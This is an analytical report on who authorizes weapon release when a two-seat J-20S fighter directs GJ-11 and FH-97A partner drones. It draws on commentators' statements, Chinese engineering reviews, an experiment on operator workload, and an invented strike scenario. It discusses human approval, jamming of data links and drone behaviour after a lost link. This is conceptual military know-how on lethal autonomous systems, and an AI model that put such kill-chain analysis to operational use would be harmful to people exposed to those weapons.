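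On the first flight, the 40 participants got about half of the answers wrong, roughly the same as if they had guessed. Eighteen of them then practised the task for 45 minutes at an ordinary computer. When they flew again a day later, their error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, and their average response time from 7.5 seconds to 6. The other 22, who hadn't practised, still got 43% wrong.

At six seconds per request, if each drone proposed a target every ninety seconds, three drones would take up 18 seconds of every ninety, and eight would take up 48. Eight drones would therefore leave the officer less than half of his or her time for the aircraft's sensors, communications and strike planning. The ninety-second interval is a setting from the experiment, and real requests would probably come in bunches. Still, American planners have discussed using enough drones that a person who had to approve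 each target could run out of time.

A back-seat officer might do better than these participants because someone else would be flying, but the experiment didn't test this, since every participant flew alone. Practice improved their answers even though their flying duties stayed the same, so an air force could get some of the benefit of a second crew member by training the pilot. The task was also narrower than approving a real strike, because participants had to work out where something was without considering whether anyone should attack it.

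### Spare capacity or a second opinion

On the first flight, a human answered the drones' proposals, but the answers were about as accurate as random guesses. If they had been real approvals, a human would have formally authorized the strikes while contributing almost no judgement. A second crew member improves on that only if he or she has enough time and information to judge the target independently and is allowed to refuse.

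The division of labour that CCTV described mainly lets the crew handle more work at once. The pilot in front concentrates on air combat, so a drone's target would normally get one person's attention, as in a single-seat fighter. The officer in the rear seat has fewer distractions than a lone pilot, but nobody checks that officer's decision unless the pilot in front stops to look as well.

Checking and keeping each other informed both take time. The pilot needs to know where the drones are before turning hard to avoid a missile, and the officer needs to know about the turn if it could interrupt the radio link. Researchers treat this kind of coordination as a burden in its own right. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study the burden of sharing several remotely piloted aircraft among several operators. Two people should therefore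 not expect to handle twice as many drones as one.

A crew could use a second opinion only for hard cases, such as a radar beside a hospital, and let the officer handle the rest alone. Wang's account of the two seats does not include this arrangement.

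## Who gives the order to attack

The most direct public statement on who orders a partner drone to attack came from Wei Dongxu, a defence commentator in Beijing, two years before AVIC first acknowledged the J-20S. In a 12 October 2022 episode of CCTV's *Military Technology* about pairing drones with stealth fighters, he said the back-seat pilot "will give orders to their 'loyal wingmen' to make offensive attacks", which would let the other pilot concentrate on flying. The English wording comes from South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*.

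Wei says both who acts and what that person does, which AVIC's designers had not done in any of their statements. Four years later, when the aircraft was already flying in public, Wang Mingliang's description went no further than assigning targets.

### What Wei and Fu claimed

Wei was forecasting "tomorrow's battlefield" and talking about stealth aircraft in general. The newspaper added the word "twin-seat" to his sentence in square brackets. His sentence would also be true if the back-seat pilot only passed on a commander's decision. If Wei was right, though, the pilot in front doesn't give the order.

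CCTV itself made the connection with the J-20. Chan, who wrote the newspaper's article, describes a computer-generated scene in which a two-seat J-20 commands several stealth attack drones that look like the GJ-11. Ge Lide, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, also spoke to CCTV. His position makes him a more interesting source than Wei, but the remarks Chan reports are about the GJ-11's compact body and internal weapons bay. Song Zhongping thought the footage showed that China had started making the two-seater to test the American concept of pairing fighters with drones, as in the Next Generation Air Dominance programme. If he was right, the air force had probably not settled its procedures by 2022.

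The programme may also be one of the "recent news reports" that Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, cited less than four weeks later. If so, he was citing commentators who were guessing about his aircraft.

Others left out the most important part of Wei's claim when they repeated it. In Asia Business Daily's *China Benchmarks US Game Changer 'NGAD'*, Wei says that one pilot will control the fighter and the other will control the drone, with no mention of the order to attack. In 2025 the South China Morning Post described the animation as showing a J-20 that controlled a formation of drones "to execute strikes". That description attributes control of the strikes to the aircraft and mentions the second pilot separately.

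Fu Qianshao's statement of September 2025 is more recent but less direct. He told Zhao that the person in the back seat would either run the electronic warfare equipment or be responsible for "coordinating the jet's own strike operations and attack drones'". He reasoned that a single pilot would be too busy to do all this in real combat.

Fu had described the job in nearly the same words in 2021, when the only official evidence of a two-seater was AVIC's computer image. By 2025 he had seen the aircraft fly over Beijing. Both times, he was probably reasoning from what a second crew member could usefully do, not from knowledge of the air force's actual arrangements.

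Fu's sentence also uses one verb, "coordinating," for strikes by the drones and by the J-20S itself. If "coordinating" includes deciding whether to fire, the back-seat officer authorizes both kinds of strike. If it only means timing and sequence, so that the drone's bomb lands before the fighter comes into range of the radar, then someone else authorizes both. Nothing else Fu said to Zhao helps settle which he meant.

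### Command, control, coordinate, authorize

English accounts use "command", "control", "coordinate" and "guide" almost interchangeably for what the back-seat officer does. The Chinese terms differ more in meaning, but they don't include 授权 (authorize), which would settle who gives the order to attack.

The usual word is 指挥 (command), which suggests a right to give orders. In 樊's report from the 2024 airshow, Zhang Xuefeng uses it for directing accompanying aircraft, loyal wingmen and an attack.

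Chinese military writers sometimes use 指挥 ("command") loosely. *协同作战无人机* (张璞 and 柴水萍, 2025), an article in the armed forces' newspaper, applies it to Australian trials in which an F-35 or an early-warning aircraft directed one to three drones, and to a European trial in which one crewed aircraft directed fifty drones in a simulated penetration of air defences. The F-35 has only one seat, and one crew could hardly have judged the fifty drones' targets one at a time. The word alone therefore doesn't show that a human approves each attack or that a second crew member commands the drones.

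The related noun 指挥员 (commander) appears in the remark about pilots becoming commanders of a formation. Deng Shuai, the chief designer of Feihong's uncrewed systems, made the remark in an interview for *“带刀侍卫”来了* (樊, 刘 and 曹, 2022), and Global Times repeated it in 2024 without naming him. Deng said the drones would help the pilot make decisions (辅助飞行员作出决策), which leaves those decisions to a human in the crewed aircraft.

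控制 (control) means operating a machine. It implies closer involvement than 指挥 (command) but less authority, because a technician can control a drone on someone else's orders. Xinmin Weekly (2021) used 控制 when it reported TWZ's guess that the person in the back seat would be a specialist "drone controller" (无人机控制者). The magazine then used 协调指挥, "coordinate and command", to describe the role in its own words. In 樊's 2024 report, 控制 appears only in the fixed expression for tactical command and control.

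In the air force's anniversary film of November 2025, a J-20 pilot reports by radio "already collaborating with Xuanlong", the call sign of a GJ-11 drone. "Collaborating" is probably a translation of 协同 (coordinate), the neutral word that AVIC used for the J-20S and drones. The film is one of the few places where the air force itself describes the relationship between the fighter and drones.

Song and Fu both spoke, in English translation, of guiding drones to their targets. The usual Chinese word would be 引导, and Deng's interview shows that it need not imply authority to approve an attack. Deng's company describes a tactic in which an FH-97A flies ahead of the formation, collects data precise enough to aim a missile and sends it back, guiding the crewed fighter to fire first (引导主战机先敌开火). That doesn't mean the drone authorizes the pilot's shot. A back-seat officer who guides a drone to a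 radar may likewise be supplying a position for an attack that someone else approved.

The word 授权 (authorize) does not appear in Xinmin Weekly's account of the second seat, 樊's report, Deng's interview, the article by 张 and 柴, or *有人/无人机智能协同*, a 2024 technical review of crewed-uncrewed teaming by 吕金虎, 冉茂鹏 and colleagues. The closest term in the review is 控制权限, roughly "control permissions", which a software layer adjusts between the crewed side and the drone's own autonomous system. These permissions determine which of the two controls the drone at a given moment, not whether it may attack a particular target.

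The word's absence is weak evidence about what the air force does, because journalists describing a new aircraft rarely explain its rules of engagement, the instructions on when crews may use force.

### One radar under three arrangements

An invented attack makes the possibilities easier to compare. It is an illustration and not a description of PLA procedure.

A J-20S stays 150 kilometres from a defended coast while a GJ-11 drone carrying two bombs flies ahead. The drone's ground crew has handed control to the fighter for the attack. Before take-off, a commander approved attacks on air-defence radars along 30 kilometres of the coast, except in a port at the northern end. The drone picks up a radar on a hill. A few minutes later the radar switches off, and a similar signal comes from a lorry parked just outside the port.

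| Step | Officer approves each weapon release | Officer assigns the target | Officer gives a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone detects the hill radar and reports it | The drone detects the hill radar and reports it | The drone detects the hill radar |
| Identify | The officer checks the signal and an image | The officer checks the signal and an image | The drone's software matches the signal to a known type |
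| Assign the target | The officer picks the hill radar | The officer picks the hill radar | The software picks the hill radar |
| Authorize the attack | The officer, just before release | The officer when assigning the target, or a commander earlier | Nobody decides on this radar; the commander approved the type and the area |
| Release the weapon | The drone drops the bomb on the officer's command | The drone's computer chooses the moment | The drone's computer chooses the moment |
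| Call it off | The officer withholds approval | The officer must get a message through in time | The officer must first find out what the drone is attacking |

If the officer has to approve each weapon release, the drone must send a new picture of the lorry and wait. The officer can see that the lorry is close to the port, and can then ask for another pass or leave it alone. Jamming their communications would stop the attack.

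If the officer has assigned the hill radar and turned to other work, the drone is allowed to bomb the hill, where the silent radar presumably still stands. It is not allowed to attack the lorry, because nobody assigned it. The drone can keep to that limit only if its software can tell two similar radars apart. The officer's judgement may also be several minutes old by the time the bomb falls, so the drone would have to detect a bus that had stopped on the hill in the meantime.

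If the officer has told the drone to suppress the radars on that stretch of coast, the software would classify the lorry as a legitimate target. The drone could bomb the hill and then the lorry, and the officer might first learn of the lorry when the drone reports hitting it. Humans would have made real decisions about this attack, including leaving out the port, but no human would have authorized the strike on the lorry.

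吕 and colleagues similarly sort formations by the drone's degree of autonomy. In a fully centralized formation, the drone supports the crewed aircraft. In a partly centralized one, the crewed aircraft helps the drone make decisions, whereas Deng has the drone helping the pilot decide. In a formation without a centre, the drone can decide for itself and works with the crewed aircraft as an equal. A back-seat officer could do much the same work in Deng's formation as in the partly centralized one, sorting information and sending messages, but the final choice of target would be made in the crewed aircraft in the first case and in the drone in the second.

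The arrangement can also change during a flight. The review describes a 2020 study by Roth, Schulte and others in which software does more or less on its own depending on how busy the crew is. The study concerns help with managing the aircraft and planning missions, and the review doesn't mention weapons. If an air force applied the same principle to attacks, the officer could start by approving each weapon release and end up supervising a mission, and the change would come when he or she had the least time to notice it.

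### Which arrangement the quotations fit

Deng's remark about helping the pilot to decide best fits human approval of each release, because the drone gathers information and the human makes the choice. It could also describe an officer who uses that information to assign a target. Wang's phrase about assigning targets fits an officer who does so and leaves the rest to the drone. But it doesn't exclude closer control, because an officer who must approve each release also has to assign targets first.

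Song says the J-20S can guide drones to carry out strikes, which supports the same reading as Wang's claim unless "guide" only means passing on a position. Xinmin Weekly's reference to a large number (大量) of drones fits a mission order better, as does Wu Peixin's general remark about drones that hit targets by themselves. The phrase "mission-level commands" in 吳's article also fits a mission order better, though it may not be Chinese.

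Wei's statement, the most direct of them, fits every arrangement in the table, because "drop the bomb now", "attack the radar on the hill" and "attack the radars along this coast" are all orders to make an offensive attack. Fu's "coordinating" fits them all too, and would also fit one in which the drone's ground crew approves the attack and the officer only makes sure it happens at the right time.

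None of these people was addressing who approves a strike, so the radio link is a better guide than a count of their quotations. 吕 and colleagues point out that a crewed aircraft slipping through enemy defences must stay silent to avoid early detection. Approving each weapon release requires the drone to send a picture and the fighter to reply, possibly several times for one target. Deng says the FH-97A can send data over a link that is hard to intercept, which reduces the risk of transmitting but doesn't remove it. A crew that wants to stay hidden would rather send one short order and then only listen.

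Technical limits, however, are a reason not to give drones broad mission orders. 张 and 柴 rate two partner drones, Australia's MQ-28A and Russia's S-70, as able to navigate and recognize targets by themselves but still dependent to some extent on an operator's control and clear instructions (明确指示). They write that most countries' partner drones are at that level or the one below. They don't rate any Chinese drone, but if the GJ-11 is roughly comparable, a broad mission order would be hard for it to carry out.

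These pressures make target assignment the most likely of the three for a J-20S and a GJ-11 today, because it lets the fighter transmit little while a human still chooses the target. This is an inference from engineering, and the air force may have chosen differently for reasons of discipline or law. Chinese engineers were still debating how to balance autonomy against coordination when 王海峰 (2024), in *高性能协同作战无人机的发展与思考*, listed that trade-off among the design choices that deserved attention.

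### Authority inside the cockpit

Even if the order comes from the back seat, the person sitting there may not be in charge. Wei calls that person a pilot, Fu an operator, and Zhang Xuefeng a "mission commander". Only Zhang's term refers to authority, but commanding a mission and commanding the aircraft can be separate jobs. A mission commander might decide what the drones attack while the pilot in front makes the final decision on anything that endangers the fighter.

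In one possible model, from a study by Roth and Schulte, a pilot looks after the crewed aircraft's navigation, communications and other systems, while a commander plans the mission for both that aircraft and the drones. If the J-20S worked like this, the back-seat officer would choose the fighter's tasks as well as the drones', and the pilot in front would carry them out. That role is more senior than CCTV's description suggests, since CCTV puts the front-seat pilot in charge of air combat. 吕 and colleagues present the model as one piece of foreign research among many and don't connect it with the J-20S.

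Two of Fu's other suggestions make it risky to infer rank from the seat. One is that the J-20S could be used to train new pilots. On a training flight, one of the two people is presumably an instructor, who outranks the student in the air regardless of seat. The other is that the officer in the rear could use backup flight controls if the pilot in front is incapacitated. That officer would then have to fly home, and might still have to decide whether the drones may attack.

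It is also unclear whether the front-seat pilot can veto an attack. Rank alone wouldn't make a veto effective. If the rear console sends commands straight to the drone, the pilot can object only after hearing about the attack, which may be too late during an air battle. Designers could require both crew members to consent before the drone receives a release command, but this would interrupt the pilot each time. Neither Wei nor Fu mentions such a rule.

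Regardless of the regulations, the pilot has a crude veto, because he or she can turn the fighter away and perhaps break the radio link to the drone. In the hypothetical attack, that would save the hill radar if the drone were waiting for approval to release its weapon. If the drone already had its target or mission, turning away would only prevent the crew from stopping it.

### What the crew would have to clear with higher command

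吕 and colleagues give the clearest Chinese account of how authority might be divided between ground and air. They summarize a 2020 model by 王新尧 and others, in which a central command post draws up the battle plan and a ground station plans the drones' mission before they set off. Crewed and uncrewed aircraft then fly to the combat area, where the crewed aircraft controls the drones as they search and attack together (由有人机控制无人机进行协同探测和攻击).

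The last stage is the strongest use of 控制 (control) in the review because it explicitly covers attacks, but someone on the ground could still have authorized them. The model deals with strikes on other aircraft, whose positions nobody can list before take-off, so people in the air have to make at least some of the choices. If the target were a radar at a fixed site, the command post could name it in the plan, and the back-seat officer would then be carrying out a decision that was already complete.

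The review's case for controlling drones from the air is that operators on the ground can't keep up with a fast-changing battle, while a crew nearby can give orders in real time. The crew would lose much of that advantage if it had to ask the ground for permission before every attack, and it would also have to transmit each request. This is a good reason to expect the air force to delegate some decisions to the crew, but it doesn't prove that the air force has done so, because putting the controls in the fighter doesn't automatically give the crew the authority to order attacks.

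The anniversary film contains a small hint that the J-20 pilot answers to someone else. In the line that the South China Morning Post quotes, the pilot says "Weilong 01 received", using the J-20's call sign, before reporting working with the drone. Pilots say "received" to acknowledge a message, so in the film's story somebody has just sent one. According to The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025), a J-16D, the electronic warfare version of the J-16, was flying with the J-20 and the drone, so the message could have come from there or from a controller on the ground. The scene is promotional, and the line is about flying together, not attacking.

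A commander would have reason to keep some decisions, because the first shot in a crisis over Taiwan could start a war, and a strike on another country's territory could bring that country into one. A back-seat officer might be free to attack any radar that is tracking the formation once fighting has started, but need permission to attack the same radar an hour earlier. PLA rules of engagement would have to specify which attacks need permission. 张 and 柴 don't discuss such rules in their article, even though it appeared in the armed forces' own newspaper and deals with partner drones at length. They write that the drones have an operator or a commander, but don't give that person's rank within the crew or place in the chain of command.

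### Who could call the attack off

At least four people might want to stop the GJ-11 in the invented attack: the back-seat officer, the pilot in front, someone in the drone's control cabin and the commander who approved the area. Each may know something the others don't. For example, the officer sees the drone's latest image, while the commander may have just learned that a ceasefire has begun. A sensible rule would let any of them cancel an attack, even if only one can order it, but neither the commentators nor the engineers describe such a rule.

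吕 and colleagues consider unexpected events in crewed-uncrewed teaming common and serious in their effects, but call research on handling them "very lacking" (非常欠缺). Among the field's challenges, they list how to ensure that the mission is completed if communications fail or a drone breaks down. That is a natural goal for a reconnaissance flight, but a drone carrying bombs that completes its mission after losing the link would be attacking when nobody can call it back.

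Zhang and Chai want future drones to respond flexibly, as a person would, even when human control fails (人为控制失效). A person who lost contact on the way to an attack might carry on because the order still stood, or turn back because it might have changed. The designers of the GJ-11 drone would have to decide before take-off which of these it should do. They would also have to decide which order it obeys if the officer in the J-20S's back seat tells it to attack and the control cabin tells it to return.

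## What the drone is said to decide for itself

The drone's software has to supply any details that the back-seat officer's order leaves out. These are few when the order is to drop a bomb, but they include the choice of radar when the order is to suppress the radars along a coast. Chinese engineers and commentators disagree about how much a partner drone could decide for itself. Some describe an assistant that gathers information for the pilot, and others describe a machine that finds its own way to a target and destroys it.

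### An assistant with missiles

Deng Shuai, the Feihong designer who said that pilots would become commanders of a formation, described the FH-97A in the 2022 interview by 樊, 刘 and 曹. He called it a sensor, an ammunition store and, above all, the pilot's smart assistant (智能助手). He said each drone would collect information about its part of the battle, then filter and merge it into an overall picture to help the pilot decide. Defense Mirror's *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* (2022) named Deng in English.

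Deng's comparison of the drone to an ammunition store implies that the fighter's crew decides when to fire. Three tactics in the interview fit this, since the drone fires nothing in any of them. The FH-97A flies ahead of support aircraft to warn them of threats, scouts and jams air defences so that fighters can get through, or finds enemy aircraft for a fighter to shoot down. But 樊, 刘 and 曹 also report that its internal bay holds eight miniature air-to-air missiles, and they don't explain how it would come to fire one.

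Even an unarmed assistant would influence the decision, because its software selects what the human sees. 吕 and colleagues, in their review of crewed-uncrewed teaming, describe three ways to combine information from several sensors:

- Raw data. This takes a lot of bandwidth, so they consider it suitable for sensors on the same aircraft.
- Extracted features, such as the type of a radar signal. They recommend this for sharing between a crewed aircraft and a drone.
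- Conclusions. This requires a more intelligent drone, and they envisage it mainly for systems that include the pilot's own judgement.

If the J-20S works with features, the back-seat officer would approve an attack based on details the drone's software had picked out. Software that looks for radars might report the signal type and position correctly but omit a bus parked next to the antenna. The officer could ask for a picture, but sending it would take more time and use more of the radio link. 吕 and colleagues also write that drones sense precisely and consistently but understand poorly, so the filtering is likely to go wrong where the surroundings matter most.

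Deng was describing an earlier design. Newdick points out that the FH-97A that appeared in December 2026 looks considerably different. Details such as the eight missiles may no longer apply.

### Wu's drones and Song's two kinds of teaming

Wu Peixin, the industry observer, described the more independent drone to Zhao after the September 2025 parade. He first said that a pilot in the crewed fighter would direct several strike drones and have them fire missiles. He then said that the drones "will also be able to" detect enemy signals, "autonomously chart out a route" through the defences and take out the targets.

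"Autonomously" clearly applies to the route, but less clearly to the attack. A drone could find its own way to a radar and still wait for permission to bomb it. Wu also said that drones could "even hit the targets by themselves". This could mean that they attack without human approval, but he had just called drones expendable, so he may have meant that they could crash into the target.

Wu's forecast is more plausible because the target he chose is a radar. A radar can be detected when it transmits, and software can compare its signal with a library of known types. That is much easier than telling an army lorry from a civilian one in a photograph. But a match wouldn't show that a commander had put the area around the radar off limits.

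Song Zhongping expects crewed aircraft to control some drones that scout, attack and guide weapons to distant targets, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (16 November 2026). He put true air-combat drones in a separate category because they would need highly advanced artificial intelligence to accompany fighters as "genuine unmanned wingmen". He said those drones are still under development and "not yet a reality".

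By Song's account, a J-20S that directs GJ-11s today would be controlling them, which agrees with his 2024 remark that the J-20S can guide drones to carry out strikes. But Song was classifying drones by their capabilities, not by who approves their attacks. A crewed aircraft could control a drone by giving it a broad mission and letting it choose the targets, while a drone that excels at air combat could still need permission to fire.

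Within weeks of Song's remark, the air force was displaying the GJ-12 as a wingman with weapons for air targets. This doesn't contradict his remark, because carrying an air-to-air missile is much easier than fighting alongside a J-20. In the same Global Times article, the magazine editor Wang Yanan says the GJ-3A also has air-to-air capability, even though it is a long-endurance reconnaissance drone, not a fighter. 环时枢密院十号 likewise expected drones' ability to fight alone to stay limited for a long time.

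### Capability levels and automatic target assignment

Chinese engineers often grade teaming between crewed aircraft and drones in levels. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses five levels. The table shows part of this scheme.

| Level | What the crewed aircraft does | What the drone can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanges data with the drone through a ground station | Follow a fixed control scheme |
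| 2 | Receives the drone's data directly | Diagnose faults and reconfigure itself |
| 3 | Controls the drone's payload | Make decisions and replan its mission as the situation changes |
| 4 | Controls the drone's flight | Cooperate with other drones or systems |
| 5 | Controls the drone's launch and recovery | Learn by itself and organize itself in a swarm |

The middle column resembles the levels in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control that the paper cites. Human control and machine independence increase together in this scheme, so a high level doesn't mean the crew has handed over its decisions. "Payload" can mean a camera or a weapon, so at level 3 a crew might release a bomb while the drone replans its own flight. However, none of the five levels specifies who approves an attack.

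Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Key Capabilities and Technologies for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, propose that future partner drones should exceed autonomy level 5. They must mean a different scale from the one in the table, which stops at 5. 吕 and colleagues mention an American scale with ten levels and a Chinese one with nine. A level is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is named. Even then, it would measure the drone's abilities, which may go well beyond what the air force permits.

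Zhang and colleagues compare methods for dividing up tasks, which bears more directly on the back-seat officer. In a centralized method, one computer plans for the whole formation, while in a distributed method the drones divide the tasks among themselves, for example by auction. One drone signals that it has found a radar. Each of the others calculates a bid for the task, perhaps from its distance and remaining weapons, and the drone with the best bid gets it. If the enemy shoots down that drone, the rest can bid again.

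Zhang and colleagues rate distributed methods as fast, flexible and robust, but think today's drones lack the intelligence and computing power to produce a good overall plan. If engineers fix that, software could take over target assignment, the job Wang Mingliang gave to the back-seat officer. The officer could still approve or reject the result if the drones wait for an answer.

吕 and colleagues describe pinning control (牵制控制), another way for one person to direct many drones. The person steers a few key drones, and the others adjust their movements to those around them. As 吕 and colleagues present it, the method governs the group's behaviour and has no separate step for weapons. An air force that used it in an attack would need to add such a step, or most of the drones might follow their neighbours into the attack without any instruction from the officer.

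The same review comes close to naming human supervision as the model. Its example of joint planning is a system with the human "on the loop" (人在回路上), in which the pilot, the fighter's decision aid and the drones' software each have some autonomy. The example covers dividing up tasks and planning routes, not weapon release. But the review also describes dependence on human decisions as a handicap in a fast-changing battle and calls for more artificial intelligence to overcome it.

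### What the makers offered in 2026

By December 2026, Feihong was promoting the FH-97A as more than an assistant. According to Newdick, the company claimed that the drone can detect and engage a target after an operator gives permission. This is the closest any maker came to addressing weapon release. Unlike Deng's drone, which found targets for a fighter to shoot at, the FH-97A attacks them itself.

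Feihong also makes Hongshan, a system that manages missions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) describes how Hongshan has grown since 2024, when the company demonstrated it with coordinated swarm flights. The new version connects different kinds of uncrewed vehicles, uses artificial intelligence to complete several tasks and supports "closed-loop operations". In engineering, a closed-loop system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself. A human can be part of the loop, so the phrase doesn't mean that the drones attack without approval. Feihong might use Hongshan on the FH-97A, but that is a guess based on their common maker.

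AVIC showed models of a light fighter in two versions, one with a cockpit and one without. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026), the commentator Fu Qianshao imagines one crewed fighter commanding several uncrewed versions of it. An unnamed expert adds that pilots would clearly understand the limits of the aircraft they were directing. That is true of speed and turning circle, which the two versions share, but it wouldn't help pilots predict which of two similar radars the uncrewed version's software would pick as a target.

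The GJ-12's tasks include close air support, according to 环时枢密院十号. This is the most delicate of the drones' jobs because it means attacking enemy troops who are near friendly ones. A soldier on the ground usually has to report where the friendly troops are, and they may have moved since take-off. The air force is unlikely to let the drone choose these targets by itself, although it might do so for radars far behind enemy lines.

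Some weapons also keep searching for targets after the drone releases them. Zhang Xuefeng said in a CCTV report cited by Global Times that the GJ-11 could carry laser-guided bombs or loitering munitions. A laser-guided bomb flies to the spot a laser marks, but a loitering munition can circle until a target appears, so approving its release may amount to approving an area. For the FH-97, the forerunner of the FH-97A, 樊, 刘 and 曹 describe munitions that form their own network after release and attack as a swarm. An officer might approve every release of such weapons without choosing any of the targets they hit.

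### When the data link fails

The J-20S needs a radio link to approve or supervise a strike, and the link is weakest where the drone attacks. In the earlier example, the fighter stays 150 kilometres from the coast while the GJ-11 approaches the hill radar. Suppose an enemy jammer is 15 kilometres from the drone. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the jammer and the fighter transmit at the same power through similar antennas, the jammer's signal is a hundred times stronger than the fighter's when it reaches the drone.

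Messages from the drone to the fighter are more likely to get through, because the jammer is about as far from the fighter as the drone is. The link may therefore fail in only one direction. The back-seat officer could see a bus pull up beside the radar but be unable to send that information to the drone.

In 2022, Deng described ways to protect the link. He said that antennas built into the FH-97A's skin make it resistant to jamming, and that the drones can network with each other and with crewed aircraft. That might let one drone relay a message to another. Zhan and colleagues also list jam-resistant communications among the technologies that partner drones need. These measures make a link failure less likely, but the drone still needs instructions for when one happens. Deng said the drone can complete its mission on its second engine if one fails, but he did not explain what it does if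 the link fails.

The drone also has to detect when the link has failed. A stealth fighter's crew may stay silent on purpose, and the drone's software can have trouble distinguishing this from jamming or the loss of the fighter. The designers would probably need to set a time limit after which the software treats silence as a failure. A short limit will make the drone abandon attacks the crew still wants, while a long one may let it act on an order the crew has been trying to cancel.

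After that, the drone has four main options.

| Response | What the GJ-11 does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home without attacking | The enemy can defeat the attack by jamming alone |
| Wait | Circles until the link recovers | The officer can decide again, but the drone burns fuel near enemy missiles |
| Continue an approved attack | Bombs the hill radar | The drone carries out a decision that nobody can withdraw |
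| Choose anew | Looks for other radars and may bomb the lorry by the port | No human has decided on the new target |

吕 and colleagues come closest to the third option when they name completing the mission despite a loss of communications as a challenge for the field, but they don't say whether the mission includes an attack. 张 and 柴 want future drones to respond flexibly, which could mean choosing a new target or going home. Neither text sets rules for the GJ-11, and Deng's interview includes no mention of returning or waiting.

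The rule for what a drone does when it loses contact would be better evidence of who authorizes a strike than any of the verbs commentators use. If the officer must approve each weapon release, a drone that loses contact can only wait or return. If the officer has already assigned a target, the drone can also continue its attack. A drone that may choose a new target after losing contact must have been given a broad mission from the start.

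If heavy jamming weakens the link without cutting it, a drone might still receive a valid approval from an officer who couldn't see what they were approving. 吕 and colleagues report designing a way to coordinate a group over a channel that carries only one bit at a time. One bit is enough for an officer to answer yes or no, but a picture of the target area takes millions.

### Why air combat leaves less time

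Even with a perfect link, time would be a problem, and a much worse one against aircraft than against a fixed site. Planners can find a fixed radar days ahead, check its position against a list of forbidden places and have a commander approve it as a target before take-off. The officer can then take another minute to look at the picture, because the radar won't move.

Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close a gap of 60 kilometres in 100 seconds. In the French experiment by Hurault and colleagues, participants who had practised took about six seconds to judge a drone's statement, during which the aircraft would come 3.6 kilometres closer. A crew has time for that at long range, but at close range an opponent turning at 15 degrees a second would turn through 90 degrees in those six seconds, and the drone may have lost its shot by then.

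Some Chinese designs and proposals suggest that partner drones would fight at close range. The FH-97A's eight missiles were small enough to fit in one internal bay, so they probably had a short range. Zhan and colleagues want drones that can withstand 11 to 15 g, while fighter pilots can tolerate only about 9 g for short periods. Turning that hard would help a drone dodge missiles or win a dogfight. Song's insistence on highly advanced artificial intelligence makes sense for such fights, because a human can hardly approve each shot.

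A commander could approve targets in advance by declaring that drones may attack any hostile aircraft in a certain area. This works less well than approving a list of radar sites, because both the targets and other aircraft move. An airliner might stray into the area, or a damaged Chinese fighter might return through it without answering identification signals. The drone's software would then have to identify each aircraft, which planners can do in advance for a radar site.

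In the tactic from Deng's interview, the drone only finds the enemy aircraft and a crewed fighter shoots at it, which avoids much of this difficulty. The pilot still has to trust the drone's data and may have only seconds to check it. The fighter must also be close enough to shoot, which gives up part of the advantage of sending an armed drone ahead.

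## What has been demonstrated, and from where the drone was controlled

By the opening of the Zhuhai airshow on 7 December 2026, no public footage or report had shown a J-20S commanding a drone's weapon release. The air force has shown a GJ-11 flying in formation with a single-seat J-20, and CCTV has reported a live-fire strike by a GJ-11 whose crew was on the ground. The best-known images of a two-seat J-20 directing drones are computer-generated and come from the 2022 CCTV episode with Wei Dongxu.

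### A few seconds of formation flight

The air force released its film, *Dreaming Far* (梦远), on 11 November 2025 for its 76th anniversary. The film is about a family living near an airport, and the GJ-11 drone appears for only a few seconds of its 26 minutes, according to China Daily's *PLA releases 26-minute microfilm to mark 76th anniversary of Air Force* (2025). The drone leaves its hangar and takes off. The film then cuts to a J-16 pilot before showing the drone flying with a J-20 and a J-16D.

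In the film's story, someone other than the J-20 pilot probably brought the drone to the meeting point. Someone tells the pilot by radio that the drone "has arrived at position 6", and the pilot replies that cooperation with it is established. Nobody would have needed to report the drone's arrival if the pilot had been directing it until then. The Aviationist takes the speaker for a controller on the ground or in an early-warning aircraft. After the exchange, the pilot may have taken control of the drone or merely begun flying alongside it.

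The formation doesn't show how the drone was controlled. The drone flies in front, which Alcott Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20*, reads as a sign that it would get closer to targets than the crewed aircraft. Pilots usually keep their position by watching the aircraft ahead, so the two crewed jets could have made all the adjustments while the drone followed a route its crew had programmed before take-off. The formation would look the same if a ground crew or the J-20 pilot were steering the drone. It does suggest that the air force trusts the GJ-11 to fly near crewed aircraft.

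The Aviationist acknowledges that the source of control is unclear, yet states in a caption that the video shows single-seat J-20s can control such drones. 郭媛丹 (2025) goes further in the Global Times article *微电影《梦远》中展示三个重要场景*, writing that the formation shows the air force has "achieved" (已实现) combat teaming between crewed aircraft and drones. An unnamed expert in the article describes the J-20, "especially the J-20S", giving the drone instructions to strike heavily defended targets. The Chinese phrase for this, 下达指令, normally describes a superior passing orders down, so it is one of the stronger descriptions of the fighter's authority. But the J-20 flying with the drone in the film is a single-seater, and the drone is shown only flying in formation. The film also shows a J-20 launching a missile, but it is the fighter's own.

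Outside analysts disagree about how much the film reveals. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2025), in *PLA Watch*, think it implies that the drone is ready for practical use. TWZ, in *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*, considers the video alone insufficient to establish operational use. Satellite images had shown three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet, for about a month in August and September 2025. TWZ considers these images better evidence that the air force was at least testing the drones operationally.

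China had publicly shown crewed-uncrewed teaming two years before the film that Alcott Wei calls its first public showing. Defense Mirror's *Chinese Air Force Demos Fighter Jet- Attack Drone Teaming* (2023) describes an August 2023 CCTV report on an exercise in which the air force paired two J-16s, which are two-seat fighters, with a GJ-2, an older armed reconnaissance drone.

### The first live-fire strike

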